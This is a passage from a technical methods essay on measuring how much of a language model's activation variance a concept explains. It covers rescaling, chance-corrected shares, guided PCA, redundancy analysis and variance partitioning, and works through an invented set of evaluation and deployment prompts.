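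Removing the top component is more direct. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that component holds 99.87% of the variance, so a concept with only 0.05% of the raw total, all of it outside the component, would account for 38% of the remainder. Delisle and Tan show how misleading a raw percentage can be in this model. Their sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation vector from a few learned features, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the top component.

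If the target concept is the leading axis of variation, removing that axis also removes the concept, so the test cannot find that the concept dominates. Removing a component is defensible only after the researcher has shown that it tracks something else, such as vector length or token position. The number of components removed also matters. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following a rule of thumb of one per hundred vector entries, and the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number helped much for GPT-2.

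Whitening rotates the activations onto their principal components and rescales each component to a variance of 1. Every direction then has the same variance, so there is no leading axis to find. A two-valued concept's share of the total variance becomes R²/d, where d is the number of entries in the activation vector and R² is the fraction of the label's variance that a linear regression on the activations explains. With 4,096 entries, this share cannot exceed 0.024%. Whitening therefore ranks two-valued concepts by how well a linear regression can recover them, and it cannot be used to test whether one dominates the variation.

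A milder version adds a constant to each λⱼ before taking the square root, which keeps low-variance directions from being scaled up fully. Delisle and Tan set the constant to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. Some directions still have more variance than others, by an amount that depends on the constant.

The last option takes its scale from the model's output. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation vector and that token's output vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that any invertible linear change to the activations can be undone in the output vectors without affecting the probabilities, so training does not single out a scale. They propose an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that puts concepts at right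 angles if they can vary independently, such as language (English or French) and gender (male or female).

Their formula for output vectors uses the inverse of C, and the matching formula for activations uses C. The squared length of a transformed activation vector then equals the variance, across the vocabulary, of the score changes that x − m produces. Directions that change the relative scores of possible next tokens more are given more weight, and no compensated rescaling can alter the result. Yao and colleagues suggest the same remedy for keys, measuring the distance between two keys by how much swapping them would change the attention scores.

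This is the best-motivated scale for the final activation vector. At earlier layers, C no longer describes the vector's effect, because the remaining layers transform it before it meets the output vectors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions allow many inner products and that they have no principle for choosing one. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticizes their evidence from right angles, reporting that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. This criticism weakens the claim that the scale reflects meaning, but not its interpretation in terms of output scores.

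### How the scale changes the answer

An invented example shows how much a concept's share of the variance can depend on the scale. Activations have 100 entries, one with variance 300 and the other 99 with variance 1. The target concept accounts for half the variance of ten of the variance-1 entries, and the entries are otherwise uncorrelated. The concept therefore contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5 of the total variance of 399, a raw share of 1.3%.

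Standardization reduces the large entry's variance to 1 and the total variance to 100, which raises the concept's share to 5%. Because the ten entries move together, the concept's axis also carries some of their remaining variance. The variance along this axis is 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, more than along any other direction.

| Scale | Total variance | Concept's share | Largest axis | Is the concept the leading axis? |
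|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 399 | 1.3% | 75.2% | no |
| Top component removed | 99 | 5.1% | 5.6% | yes |
| Standardization | 100 | 5.0% | 5.5% | yes |
| Whitening | 100 | 0.9% | 1.0%, all equal | no leading axis |

The model and the concept are the same in every row, but a researcher could call the concept the leading axis by reporting only the standardized result, or negligible by reporting only the raw result.

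A study should therefore report at least two scales. One should use centring only, because this involves the fewest choices and lets others compare results. The researcher should choose the other to suit the claim, before seeing which scale favours the concept. Unit length suits a claim about what the next block receives, and the output-layer inner product suits a claim about the final vector's effect on the next token. Standardization is a reasonable default when a few entries dominate. The study should also list any tokens left out and give the first component's correlation with vector length. If the scales disagree, as they do here, the researcher should state the scale along with the claim. In this example, the concept is the leading axis of the standardized activations but accounts for 1.3% of the raw variance.

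## Measuring the share of variance the concept explains

To measure the concept's variance share, the researcher predicts all d entries of the activation vector from the concept, the reverse of what a probe does. If x is an input's activation vector, x̂ is the vector predicted from that input's concept value, and m is the mean vector, then

variance share = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − m‖²,

where both sums run over all inputs.

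Each squared length is a sum over all d entries, so the formula adds up the explained variance across entries before dividing. Computing a separate R² for each entry and averaging the results gives the variance share on the standardized scale. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) use this version in *ICON decomposition* and call it marginal R², where "marginal" means that the regression ignores every other concept.

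The sums over inputs must also come before the division. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define the measure in words as the proportion of total variance that a feature's value explains, but their printed formula computes a ratio for each input and then averages the ratios. Taken literally, the formula would let one input very close to the mean outweigh hundreds of others, because the denominator for that input is almost zero.

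### Binary, many-valued and continuous concepts

The best prediction depends on the kind of concept. In the table, p is the fraction of inputs with one of two values, D is the distance between the two group averages, and pⱼ and mⱼ are the fraction and average of the inputs with value j. For a continuous score z with mean z̄, entry i of the slope vector b is the covariance of xᵢ with z divided by the variance of z. Dividing the last column by the total variance gives the variance share.

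| Concept | Predicted activations | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | average of the input's group | p(1 − p)D² |
| Many values | average of the input's group | Σ pⱼ‖mⱼ − m‖² |
| Continuous score | m + b(z − z̄) | ‖b‖² var(z) |

The first two rows follow from splitting each input's deviation from the overall mean into two parts, x − m = (x − mⱼ) + (mⱼ − m). When these are squared and summed over all inputs, the cross terms cancel because deviations from a group's own average add up to zero. Total scatter is therefore within-group scatter plus between-group scatter, and the variance share is the between-group part divided by the total. For example, if equal numbers of prompts in three languages have group averages at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), with d = 2, the overall mean is (1, 1). The squared distances from the group averages to the overall mean are 2, 5 and 5, so the between-group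 variance is their average, 4. If the variance within each language is 6, language explains 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, of the total variance.

A rating with a few levels, such as politeness from 1 to 7, fits either of the last two rows. Treating it as continuous allows only a straight-line relationship with each entry. If very rude and very polite messages move the activations the same way and neutral messages do not, a straight line may explain none of the variance, while seven separate averages capture the pattern. Computing the share both ways is useful because a large gap between the two results shows that the relationship is curved.

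Researchers also report the share of variance explained by learned features, which differs from the share explained by the concept itself. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined a language model on sentences that it had to complete with the correct one of two names. It reports that fifteen sparse-autoencoder features related to the names explained 30.7% of the variance at the final position, compared with 99.7% for the full set of features. But a feature's strength is computed from the activations, so it can vary between prompts with identical names. The name labels might also predict variation outside those fifteen features. The share explained by the names could therefore be higher or lower than 30.7%.

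### Correcting for chance fit

Group averages fit the inputs they come from slightly too well. Even randomly shuffled labels explain, on average, q/(n − 1) of the total variance, where n is the number of inputs and q is the number of predictors. A continuous score has one predictor, and a concept with k values has k − 1. A meaningless label with 20 values would therefore explain about 1.9% of the variance across 1,000 prompts and 9.5% across 200. The number of entries in the activation vector does not affect this share, because each extra entry adds to both the total variance and the variance explained by chance. It does affect how well a probe fits by chance, because a probe uses those thousands of entries as predictors of a single label.

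One remedy is to fit the regression on some inputs and score it on others. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report several properties of an input, then fitted each regression on a validation set and calculated the share on a separate test set. They point out that this share can be negative. If the concept has no effect, the fitted group averages differ only by noise, so they predict worse than the overall mean does. With k groups of equal size and n fitting inputs, the expected share is then about −k/n, or −4% for 20 groups and 500 inputs.

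The other remedy is a formula that ecologists use for the same calculation. Their data are tables with a row for each site and a column for each species, and they want to know how much of the variation in species the environment explains. Redundancy analysis, a form of constrained ordination (which allows only axes predictable from given variables), regresses every species on the environmental variables. Legendre (2008), in *Studying beta diversity*, defines its R² as the explained sum of squares added over all species, divided by the total sum of squares added over all species. With prompts for sites and activation entries for species, this is the variance share. The adjusted version is

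adjusted share = 1 − (1 − share) × (n − 1)/(n − q − 1),

which equals zero when the raw share is exactly the chance value of q/(n − 1).

The correction can remove almost all of a raw share. If a topic label with 20 values has a raw share of 10%, its adjusted share is 8.3% with 1,000 prompts but 0.5% with 200. Peres-Neto, Legendre and colleagues (2006), in *Variation partitioning of species data matrices*, tested the formula in simulations and found it unbiased for normally distributed data and for suitably transformed species counts. An adjusted share can be slightly negative by chance, and Legendre recommends reading such values as zero.

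The adjusted share uses all the data for fitting, so it is convenient for small sets, but it assumes that the inputs are independent. A thousand prompts from ten templates contain much less independent information than n = 1,000 implies, so the correction would be too small. A held-out share has the same weakness if prompts from one template are on both sides of the split. The researcher should keep all prompts from a template, and both members of a contrast pair, on the same side.

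### Why accuracy and share come apart

A concept can be nearly perfectly decodable and still explain almost none of the variance. In a simple example of this, two equal-sized groups of activations have means a distance D apart, and each group is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in every direction.

The best boundary between the groups lies halfway between their averages, at right angles to the line joining them. A point falls on the wrong side only if it deviates from its group's average by more than D/2 along that line, towards the other group. The best possible accuracy is therefore Φ(D/(2σ)), where Φ gives the fraction of a standard bell curve below a given value. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) states the general result, which replaces D/σ with a distance that accounts for noise that is unequal or correlated across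 directions.

The variance share depends on noise in every direction. The difference between the averages contributes D²/4 to the total variance and the noise contributes σ² for each of the d entries, so

variance share = (D²/4) / (D²/4 + dσ²).

With D = 6σ and d = 4,096, accuracy is Φ(3) = 99.87% and the share is 9/(9 + 4,096) = 0.22%.

| Distance D | Best accuracy | Share, d = 2 | Share, d = 100 | Share, d = 4,096 |
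|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 84.1% | 33.3% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 4σ | 97.7% | 66.7% | 3.8% | 0.10% |
| 6σ | 99.87% | 81.8% | 8.3% | 0.22% |
| 20σ | nearly 100% | 98.0% | 50.0% | 2.4% |
| 128σ | nearly 100% | 99.95% | 97.6% | 50.0% |

In 4,096 dimensions, the averages must be 128σ apart for the concept to account for half the variance, but accuracy barely improves beyond 6σ.

These accuracies assume that the researcher knows the true averages. Estimating them tilts the estimated line away from the true one, so noise from all d directions affects the probe again. At D = 6σ and d = 4,096, a probe based on the difference between two estimated averages would be about 99.4% accurate with 500 prompts per group, but only about 90% accurate with 50. Finding a concept's direction takes more labelled examples when the concept explains a smaller share of the variance.

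Real activations do not have equal noise in every direction, so the table is only a guide. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) separates total noise from noise along the line between the two group averages, without assuming the noise has a particular shape. One measure, V, is the sum of the two groups' total variances divided by D². For groups of equal size, the variance share is 1/(1 + 2V). The directional measure is a single group's variance along the line between the averages, divided by D². When the averages are known, the error rate for inputs from that group is at most four times the directional measure, however much the activations vary in other directions.

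Luthra and colleagues tracked both measures while training four kinds of image model without labels. The directional measure fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.12, but V fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. Training thus made the classes much easier to separate without a comparable increase in their share of the variance. The experiments used only image models, so they do not show how large the gap is in a language model. An older result is consistent with these experiments. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) bounds classification error by a multiple of V, and the main part of that bound shrinks in proportion to the number of dimensions when the noise is spherical.

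### Concepts that leave the averages unchanged

For a labelled concept, the variance share counts only differences between group averages, so it is zero when the averages are identical, whatever else differs between the groups. A linear probe fails in exactly the same case. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for removing concepts from activations, proves that a linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the group averages differ. The proof covers convex losses, including the one used in logistic regression. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even when the averages are identical, nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept, and a linear score may still rank inputs from one group above those from the other more often than chance.

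A concept can explain none of the variance even when the representation fully determines it. Suppose the representations form four tight, equal-sized clusters at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the concept is whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Both coordinates together determine the concept without error. But the same-sign and opposite-sign groups each occupy two opposite corners of the square, so both have their average at the centre and the concept's share of variance is zero.

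Some of Lampinen and colleagues' networks computed features such as whether an odd number of four binary inputs were on. A network might represent the steps towards such an answer strongly and the answer itself only weakly. To allow for this, they regressed the activations on a one-hot coding of the inputs, which gives each of the 16 possible input patterns its own indicator variable. Any function of the four inputs is a weighted sum of these indicators, so the regression captures every representation of those inputs that does not involve other inputs.

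However, the resulting share is the variance explained by the four inputs together, not by the concept. In the square, one-hot coding of the corners explains all the variance, but it would do so for any concept defined on the two coordinates. The number of patterns also doubles with each added binary input, so ten inputs have 1,024 patterns, more than 1,000 prompts could cover. For natural text, nobody can list the relevant patterns.

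Distance-based measures don't require such a list. Total variance is half the average squared distance between two inputs drawn at random, so a researcher can calculate the variance share from distances alone, by comparing pairs within the same group with pairs from the whole set. The researcher can then substitute a different distance. According to R Documentation's *varpart {vegan}*, the ecology software package vegan accepts a table of dissimilarities and divides up their squares as it would otherwise divide up variance.

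Suppose the new distance treats any two different corners of the square as equally far apart. Two random inputs then lie in different clusters three-quarters of the time, and two inputs from the same group do so half the time, so the concept's share is 1 − (1/2)/(3/4), or one third. But splitting the clusters into left and right, or into top and bottom, also gives one third. The new distance detects the concept only by giving all three ways of pairing the clusters the same share. That share is also of a different total, so it can't be compared with the shares explained by the principal components of the original activations.

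A concept can also change how widely activations spread without moving their average. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, looked for this in GPT-OSS-20B and the older model BERT-large, using 100 hateful and 100 other tweets about the 2020 US election. The average distance between tweets from different groups was only 1.2% larger than the average distance within groups. They also compared the groups' covariance matrices, which record how widely the activations spread and in which directions. Shuffling the labels produced a difference at least as large 2.5% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 13% of the time in BERT-large. This weakly suggests a difference in GPT-OSS-20B, but Ponde and colleagues conclude that the distinction disappears in both average and spread. With so few tweets and 50 principal components, the test could easily have missed a modest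 effect.

The length of the activation vector could carry a concept in a similar way, if one group's vectors were longer but pointed in many directions. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models did not encode the tested concepts this way. Probes given only the vector's length stayed near chance, while probes given vectors scaled to length 1 did almost as well as probes given the original vectors. These results make it less likely that a test on averages overlooks a concept carried by length alone, though they cover only a limited set of concepts.

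A single concept's share can also leave out variation from interactions. If being in an evaluation moved the activations one way for multiple-choice prompts and equally far the opposite way for free-form prompts, the two effects would cancel in a balanced set, and context's share would be zero. Measuring the share separately within each format would reveal both effects.

### Context and format in the invented data set

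In the invented set of 1,000 prompts, the researcher centres the 4,096 activation entries without rescaling them, then regresses them on context alone and then on format alone.

| Concept (invented shares) | Raw share | Average share under shuffled labels | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 6.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Format | 14.0% | 0.1% | 13.9% |

The adjustment hardly matters here because each concept has one predictor and there are 1,000 prompts. Context clearly explains less than half of the variance. Format explains more than twice as much as context, so context is not the largest named source either. Both conclusions hold for this layer, scale and mix of prompts.

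It is unclear whether context has any effect of its own. Because context correlates with format, its share would be about 5% (0.36 × 14%) even if it had no effect, which is most of the 6% observed. It is also unclear whether context is the leading axis, because the researcher has not yet computed the principal components. The first component must account for at least 14% of the total variance, because the difference between the two format averages alone puts that much along a single line.

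The model could still represent context well, even though context explains only 6% of the variance. If the noise is spherical, a 6% share in 4,096 dimensions would put the group averages about 32σ apart, far enough for a probe to separate the groups almost without error. Rane and colleagues point out that the unexplained part of such a regression mixes the effects of unmeasured concepts with nonlinear effects of measured ones, so the remaining 94% is not all due to other concepts.

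## Comparing the concept with the largest axes of variation

Comparing a share such as context's 6% with the shares of the principal components shows whether it is large or small for a single direction in the activations. The first principal component's share is also the most that any concept's direction can explain.

### The limit on a concept's share

All the variance that a two-valued concept explains, p(1 − p)D², lies along the line joining the two group averages. Let u be a vector of length 1 along that line. The inputs also vary within each group, so

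variance along u = p(1 − p)D² + within-group variance along u.

The variance along u is therefore at least p(1 − p)D². It is at most λ₁, the variance of the first principal component, because no direction has more variance. Dividing both bounds by the total variance shows that a two-valued concept's share of the variance cannot exceed the first component's share.

If the first principal component explains 8% of the variance, no two-valued concept can explain more than 8%, so none can explain most of the variance. A researcher can establish this before labelling any inputs. The same limit applies to a straight-line fit on a continuous score, because in both cases the predicted activations lie on one line.

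A concept with k values divides the representations into k groups. The deviations of the group averages from the overall mean, weighted by group size, add up to zero, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions. No other set of k − 1 perpendicular directions captures more variance than the first k − 1 principal components, so the concept cannot explain more variance than those components do together. If the first four components capture 8%, 6%, 5% and 4% of the variance, a concept with five values can explain at most 23%. For a topic label with 20 values, the limit is the combined share of the first 19 components, which may be too high to rule anything out.

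The limit can be very strict for language models. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, the first component's share of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B was only 2.9%, so no two-valued property of the remaining tokens could explain more than that, even if a probe could read it easily. When they included all tokens, the limit ruled out almost nothing.

### Finding the concept among the components

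The simplest test of alignment is the cosine between u and v₁, the direction of the first component:

cosine = |u · v₁|.

The absolute value is needed because a component's sign is arbitrary. The direction u should come from the group averages, not from a fitted probe's weights. Fitting a probe tends to put less weight on directions with a lot of unrelated variation, so the weights can be poorly aligned with the first component even when the averages differ along it.

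The concept's direction u can have a low cosine with the first component and still have high variance. Suppose the first component holds 10.0% of the variance, the second holds 9.9%, and u lies exactly along the second. The cosine with the first component is then zero, although u has almost as much variance as any direction can. When two components are this close in variance, a slightly different sample of inputs could also swap their order.

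Regressing each component on the concept gives a fuller picture. Each input has a score on component j, namely vⱼ · (x − m), and the regression gives Rⱼ², the fraction of that score's variance that the concept explains. The components are only a rotated set of axes for the same space, so these fractions add up to the variance share when weighted by the components' variances:

variance share = Σ λⱼRⱼ² / Σ λⱼ.

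A component that holds 30% of the variance and has an R² of 0.1 contributes 3 percentage points to the concept's share. One that holds 1% and has an R² of 0.9 contributes 0.9 points. The larger component contributes more even though the concept predicts it far less well.

Biologists have used this approach to study batch effects, differences between samples caused by when, where or how a laboratory processed them. In *A Novel Statistical Method to Diagnose, Quantify and Correct Batch Effects*, Nyamundanda, Poudel and colleagues (2017) pooled gene-expression data for 110 samples from two studies of colorectal cancer. They tested nine components against two labels, the study a sample came from and whether its tissue was tumour or normal. The study had a significant effect on the first two components, and the tissue type on the first three.

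The first component therefore could not be attributed to either label alone. When Nyamundanda and colleagues discarded the two components that carried the batch effect, they also removed much of the tumour difference. The components still associated with the tumour difference held 9% of the remaining variance, compared with 30% and 27% after two methods that subtracted only the batch effect. A researcher who names a component after the first concept found to correlate with it may similarly overlook other concepts that the component carries. Chua and Desaire (2026), in *Detecting and Quantifying Variability in Mass Spectrometry-Based Metabolomics Datasets*, also warn against attributing clusters in a PCA plot to one factor, because correlated factors can produce similar clusters.

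### Guided PCA

*A new statistic for identifying batch effects in high-throughput genomic data* (Reese, Archer and colleagues, 2013) proposed guided PCA as a formal test for batch effects. The method uses the centred data X, with one row per input, and a table Y, with one row per input and one column per group, containing a 1 where the input belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. Ordinary PCA finds the main axes of X, while guided PCA finds those of Y′X, where Y′ is Y with its rows and columns swapped. Each row of Y′X corresponds to one group and equals the group's size times the difference between its mean and the overall mean.

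With two groups, the two rows point in opposite directions along the same line, so the first guided axis is u. The test statistic is

δ = variance of the data along the first guided axis / variance along the first ordinary component.

It cannot exceed 1, because the first ordinary component has the largest variance of any direction.

Later papers define δ differently. Hui, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of batch sensitization in missing value imputation*, define it as the proportion of total variance due to batch effects. Martínez-Sena, Luongo and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring of system conditioning after blank injections in untargeted UPLC-MS metabolomic analysis*, define it as the ratio above. The inconsistency probably comes from the software guide, Reese (2013), *The gPCA Package for Identifying Batch Effects in High-Throughput Genomic Data*, which describes δ as a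 proportion of total variance but gives the formula for the ratio. The package's code, *R/gPCA.batchdetect.R*, computes the ratio, so that is the definition to use.

δ divides all the variance along the guided axis, including variation within the groups, by the variance of one component, so it is not a share of total variance. If two group averages differ by a tiny amount exactly along the first component, δ is 1 even though the concept accounts for almost none of the total variance.

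In the guide's worked example, which has 500 samples and 1,000 features, δ is 0.572. The guide calculates that batch explains 96.3% of the total variation, but batch can explain at most about 2.1%. According to the code, the 96.3% comes from comparing two fractions with different denominators. One is the first guided axis's fraction of the variance along the guided axes alone, and the other is the first ordinary component's fraction of the total variance. If G is the share of total variance along all the guided axes together, the calculation reduces to 1 − G/δ. Setting this equal to 0.963 gives G = 0.572 × 0.037, or about 2.1%. G is an upper limit on what batch can explain because all the differences between batch averages lie along the guided axes.

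δ can also be high by chance. When Reese shuffled the batch labels 1,000 times, δ ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55. Random differences between group averages tend to be largest along the directions in which the data vary most, so even meaningless labels give a guided axis that leans towards the leading components. Collecting more inputs makes these differences smaller but does not change the directions they tend to take. The cosine with the first component has the same problem, so both statistics need to be compared with their values under shuffled labels.

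### Redundancy analysis and the eigenvalue ratio

Redundancy analysis separates explained from unexplained variance. After the regression that gives the variance share, it runs PCA on the fitted values, as *Disentangling linkages between satellite-derived indicators of forest structure and productivity* describes. The resulting axes are called constrained axes, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the fitted values along it. A two-valued concept gives one constrained axis, u, with eigenvalue p(1 − p)D². PCA on the residuals gives the unconstrained axes.

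Palaeoecologists compare the first eigenvalue of each kind to decide whether fossils can be used as a record of past conditions. In *Species‐environment relationships of coastal diatoms from the Sept‐Îles region, Gulf of St‐Lawrence*, Arseneault and Saulnier‐Talbot (2025) made this comparison for diatoms, microscopic algae whose shells survive in sediment. They sampled 35 sites on the Québec coast and modelled past conditions only from variables with a ratio above 0.5.

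| Variable | First constrained axis | First unconstrained axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 7.83% | 8.81% | 0.89 |
| Water clarity | 6.95% | 10.01% | 0.69 |
| Dissolved silica | 3.70% | 13.57% | 0.27 |
| Magnesium | 3.34% | 14.93% | 0.22 |

Temperature and water clarity passed the 0.5 threshold. But that is a lenient standard for dominance, since a concept can pass even when an unexplained axis has twice the variance of the concept's axis. Even for temperature, the largest unexplained axis had slightly more variance than the concept's axis.

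A ratio above 1 is a much stronger result. For a two-valued concept, it guarantees that the angle between u and the first principal component of the original data is less than 45 degrees. The exact limit is half the angle whose sine is 1/ratio, so a ratio of 2 guarantees an angle of at most 15 degrees. This guarantee only applies when the denominator comes from the leftover variation. If the researcher divides by the first eigenvalue of ordinary PCA instead, the ratio can never exceed 1.

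The ratio can understate how much variation a concept with many values explains. For example, a topic label that explains 30% of the variance, spread evenly over 15 axes, has a first constrained eigenvalue of 2% of the variance.

The choice of variables can also affect the result. In the diatom study, no environmental variable reached 0.5 when Arseneault and Saulnier‐Talbot included both floating and bottom-dwelling species, so they continued with the bottom-dwelling ones alone. This was reasonable for building a predictive model, but in a test of dominance it would mean selecting the data until a concept passed. A high ratio also cannot distinguish a concept from its confounds. Arseneault and Saulnier‐Talbot point out that temperature may stand in for something they did not measure, such as the eelgrass meadow in the warmer bay, where several of the warm-water species live.

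### Principal variance component analysis

Principal variance component analysis (PVCA) compares how much variation several measured factors explain. The researcher runs PCA and keeps enough components to reach a chosen fraction of the total variance, often between 60% and 90%. They then use a regression model to divide each component's variance among the factors, their interactions and an unexplained remainder. Finally, they weight these results by the components' variances and add them up to get one percentage per factor.

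Chen, Grennan and colleagues (2011), in *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data*, used PVCA to compare six ways of correcting batch effects. In simulated data on 100 samples, batch explained 30.4% of the variation before correction, and the interaction between batch and biological group explained another 22.1%. Biological group, the property of interest, explained only 1.4%, even though the data were built so that all 991 genes differed between the two groups. A property can therefore affect every measurement and still explain little of the overall variation. After correction, biological group explained between 17% and 40%, depending on the method.

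A similar pattern appeared in real data from three laboratories that had measured brain tissue from the same 62 people. The laboratory accounted for 42% of the variation and the processing date for 7%. The largest factor besides these two, the time between death and tissue collection, accounted for 9%.

These percentages refer only to the variance in the components that Chen and colleagues kept. Seven components were enough to reach their 60% threshold in the brain data, so the laboratory's 42% corresponds to at least 25% of the total variance (0.42 × 0.60). The threshold can also hide a concept whose effect is mostly in small components that the researcher drops. Nyamundanda and colleagues criticize PVCA for having no standard rule for choosing the number of components and no formal significance test.

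Researchers usually don't need to drop any components when analyzing activations. A regression on all d entries takes little compute, and its result applies to the total variance. PVCA's treatment of several factors and their interactions is still useful, and a researcher can keep it while including every component.

### Nearest neighbours

Another method compares concepts by looking at which inputs lie close together, without using axes. For each input, the researcher finds the k nearest neighbours and counts how many share its value for the concept. To compare two concepts, the researcher counts only neighbours that match the input on one concept and differ on the other. With images of tissue, for example, a researcher could count neighbours with the same tumour type from a different hospital, and neighbours with a different tumour type from the same hospital. If the first count is larger,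 tumour type has more influence than hospital on which images lie close together in the model's representation.

The counts need a baseline, because common combinations of context and format provide more potential neighbours. In the invented data set, the baseline happens to be the same for both kinds of match. A multiple-choice evaluation prompt has 100 possible neighbours that match it only in context and 100 that match it only in format. A free-form evaluation prompt has 400 of each.

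Neighbour counts can detect concepts that averages miss. In the earlier example of four tight clusters at the corners of a square, the concept was whether the two coordinates had the same sign, and its variance share was zero. Each point's nearest neighbours are in its own corner, so they have the same concept value as the point. But they also have the same sign on each coordinate, so the count would be just as high for those two properties.

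Neighbour counts can also be high when the concept's share of the variance is small. In the earlier example with equal noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, a concept whose group averages were six standard deviations apart had a share of 0.22%. With 500 inputs per group, about two-thirds of an input's ten nearest neighbours would belong to its own group. At 20 standard deviations, where the share is 2.4%, practically all ten would. With so many dimensions, the distances from one input to the others are nearly equal, so a small systematic difference can determine which are nearest.

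*Development and comparison of evaluation metrics for batch correction reveals performance differences* (Laiho, Laitinen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such measures track a known effect. The researchers mixed original and batch-corrected gene-expression data in steps of 10%, then checked whether each measure could distinguish the steps. The comparison included neighbour counts, a test of whether random neighbourhoods are well mixed, PVCA and guided PCA. Measures that compare distances between groups with distances within groups did best. The most informative version was usually the separation of batches divided by the separation of biological groups.

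This is evidence for measuring a concept against a rival rather than in isolation. It also gives some reason to prefer distance-based measures over neighbour counts, although the experiment used gene-expression data, not neural network activations.

### Comparing separation and concentration across layers

In a language model, both the concept's effect and the leading axis change from layer to layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracks the two together in 35 models and for seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and certainty. One measure is separation, the distance between the two group averages relative to the spread within the groups:

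S = D / √W,

where W is the mean of the two groups' total variances. The other, which Henry calls coherence, is the first component's share of the total variance, C = λ₁ / Σ λⱼ.

For groups of equal size, S is another way to express the variance share, which equals S²/(S² + 4). A separation of 1 gives a share of 20%, and a separation of 2 gives a share of 50%. The limit on a two-valued concept's share therefore applies here too, so C is always at least S²/(S² + 4).

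Separation alone doesn't measure variation along other axes. At S = 1, the first component might hold 21% of the variance, nearly all of it due to the concept, or 70%, none of it due to the concept. Coherence is calculated without the labels, so on its own it gives no information about the concept. Massive activations can push coherence above 90% at a middle layer. They also increase W, which lowers S, so the concept can appear to fade at that layer even if the distance between the averages stays the same.

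Henry recommends reading the measures together and acknowledges that high coherence may reflect variation within the groups. But Henry also treats high values of both as confirmation that the leading axis separates the groups, which doesn't follow unless the separation is very high. With S = 1 and C = 60%, the concept's direction and the first component can be at right angles. The angle is guaranteed to be less than 45 degrees only when S exceeds 2, where the concept accounts for more than half of the variation. At lower values, the researcher still has to calculate the cosine between the two directions.

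The same problem affects the score that Henry uses to rank regions of layers. The score multiplies the height of a peak in separation by a factor that increases with coherence at that layer, so any large axis raises it, even one unrelated to the concept.

### Context and the leading axis in the invented data set

In the invented set of 1,000 prompts, the first principal component accounts for 22% of the total variance. The direction from the average deployment prompt to the average evaluation prompt accounts for 9%. Context explains 6 of those 9 percentage points, and variation within the two groups makes up the other 3. After the researcher subtracts the effect of context from the activations, the largest remaining axis accounts for 21% of the original total variance.

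| Measure (invented data) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on context's share | first component's share | 22% |
| Cosine with the first component | \|u · v₁\| | 0.4 |
| Fraction of the first component explained by context | 0.06 × 0.4² / 0.22 | 4.4% |
| Guided PCA's δ | 0.09 / 0.22 | 0.41 |
| First constrained over first unconstrained eigenvalue | 0.06 / 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Separation S | √(4 × 0.06 / 0.94) | 0.51 |

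Context is not the leading axis. The eigenvalue ratio is below even the lenient threshold of 0.5. The cosine of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, and context explains less than a twentieth of the variation along the first component. Misreading δ as a proportion of total variance would put context's share at 41%, almost seven times the actual figure.

Format is a better candidate. Its share is 14%, so its δ must be at least 0.64 (0.14 / 0.22). That still doesn't make it the leading axis, because a direction with 14% of the variance could be at right angles to one with 22%.

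## Dividing the variance among correlated concepts

In the invented data set, context explains 6% of the variance and format explains 14%. The two labels correlate at 0.6, so both figures include some of the same variance. Ecologists have the same problem because environmental conditions vary with location. A regression of species on the environment therefore explains much of the same variation as a regression on the sites' coordinates. In *Partialling out the Spatial Component of Ecological Variation*, Borcard, Legendre and Drapeau (1992) proposed a way to separate the variation that only one set of variables can explain from the variation that either could explain. The method is now called variation partitioning or variance partitioning.

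### Unique, shared and unexplained parts

The method needs three regressions on the same activations: one on each concept alone and one on both together. Subtraction does the rest. For concepts A and B,

unique share of A = share of both − share of B alone,

unique share of B = share of both − share of A alone,

shared share = share of A alone + share of B alone − share of both.

In the invented data set, context and format together explain 15% of the variance.

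| Part (invented shares) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to context | 15 − 14 | 1% |
| Unique to format | 15 − 6 | 9% |
| Shared | 6 + 14 − 15 | 5% |
| Unexplained | 100 − 15 | 85% |

Context alone explains 6% of the variance, but format could explain five of those six percentage points equally well. Context therefore adds only one point to what format already explains.

The researcher should correct each share for chance fit before subtracting, because a regression with more predictors fits more noise. QCBS's *Variation partitioning*, a tutorial from a biodiversity research centre in Quebec, divides the variation in fish species across 29 sites between seven chemical variables and three topographic ones. Without the correction, 32% of the variation would be unique to chemistry, 13% unique to topography, 29% shared and 27% unexplained. With it, the figures are 24%, 11%, 23%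 and 41%. But with 1,000 prompts and two predictors, the correction changes each part by less than 0.2 percentage points. The researcher can instead calculate the shares from held-out predictions, as *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) does to divide the variance in brain activity between the language model LLaMA2-7B and a set of interpretable features.

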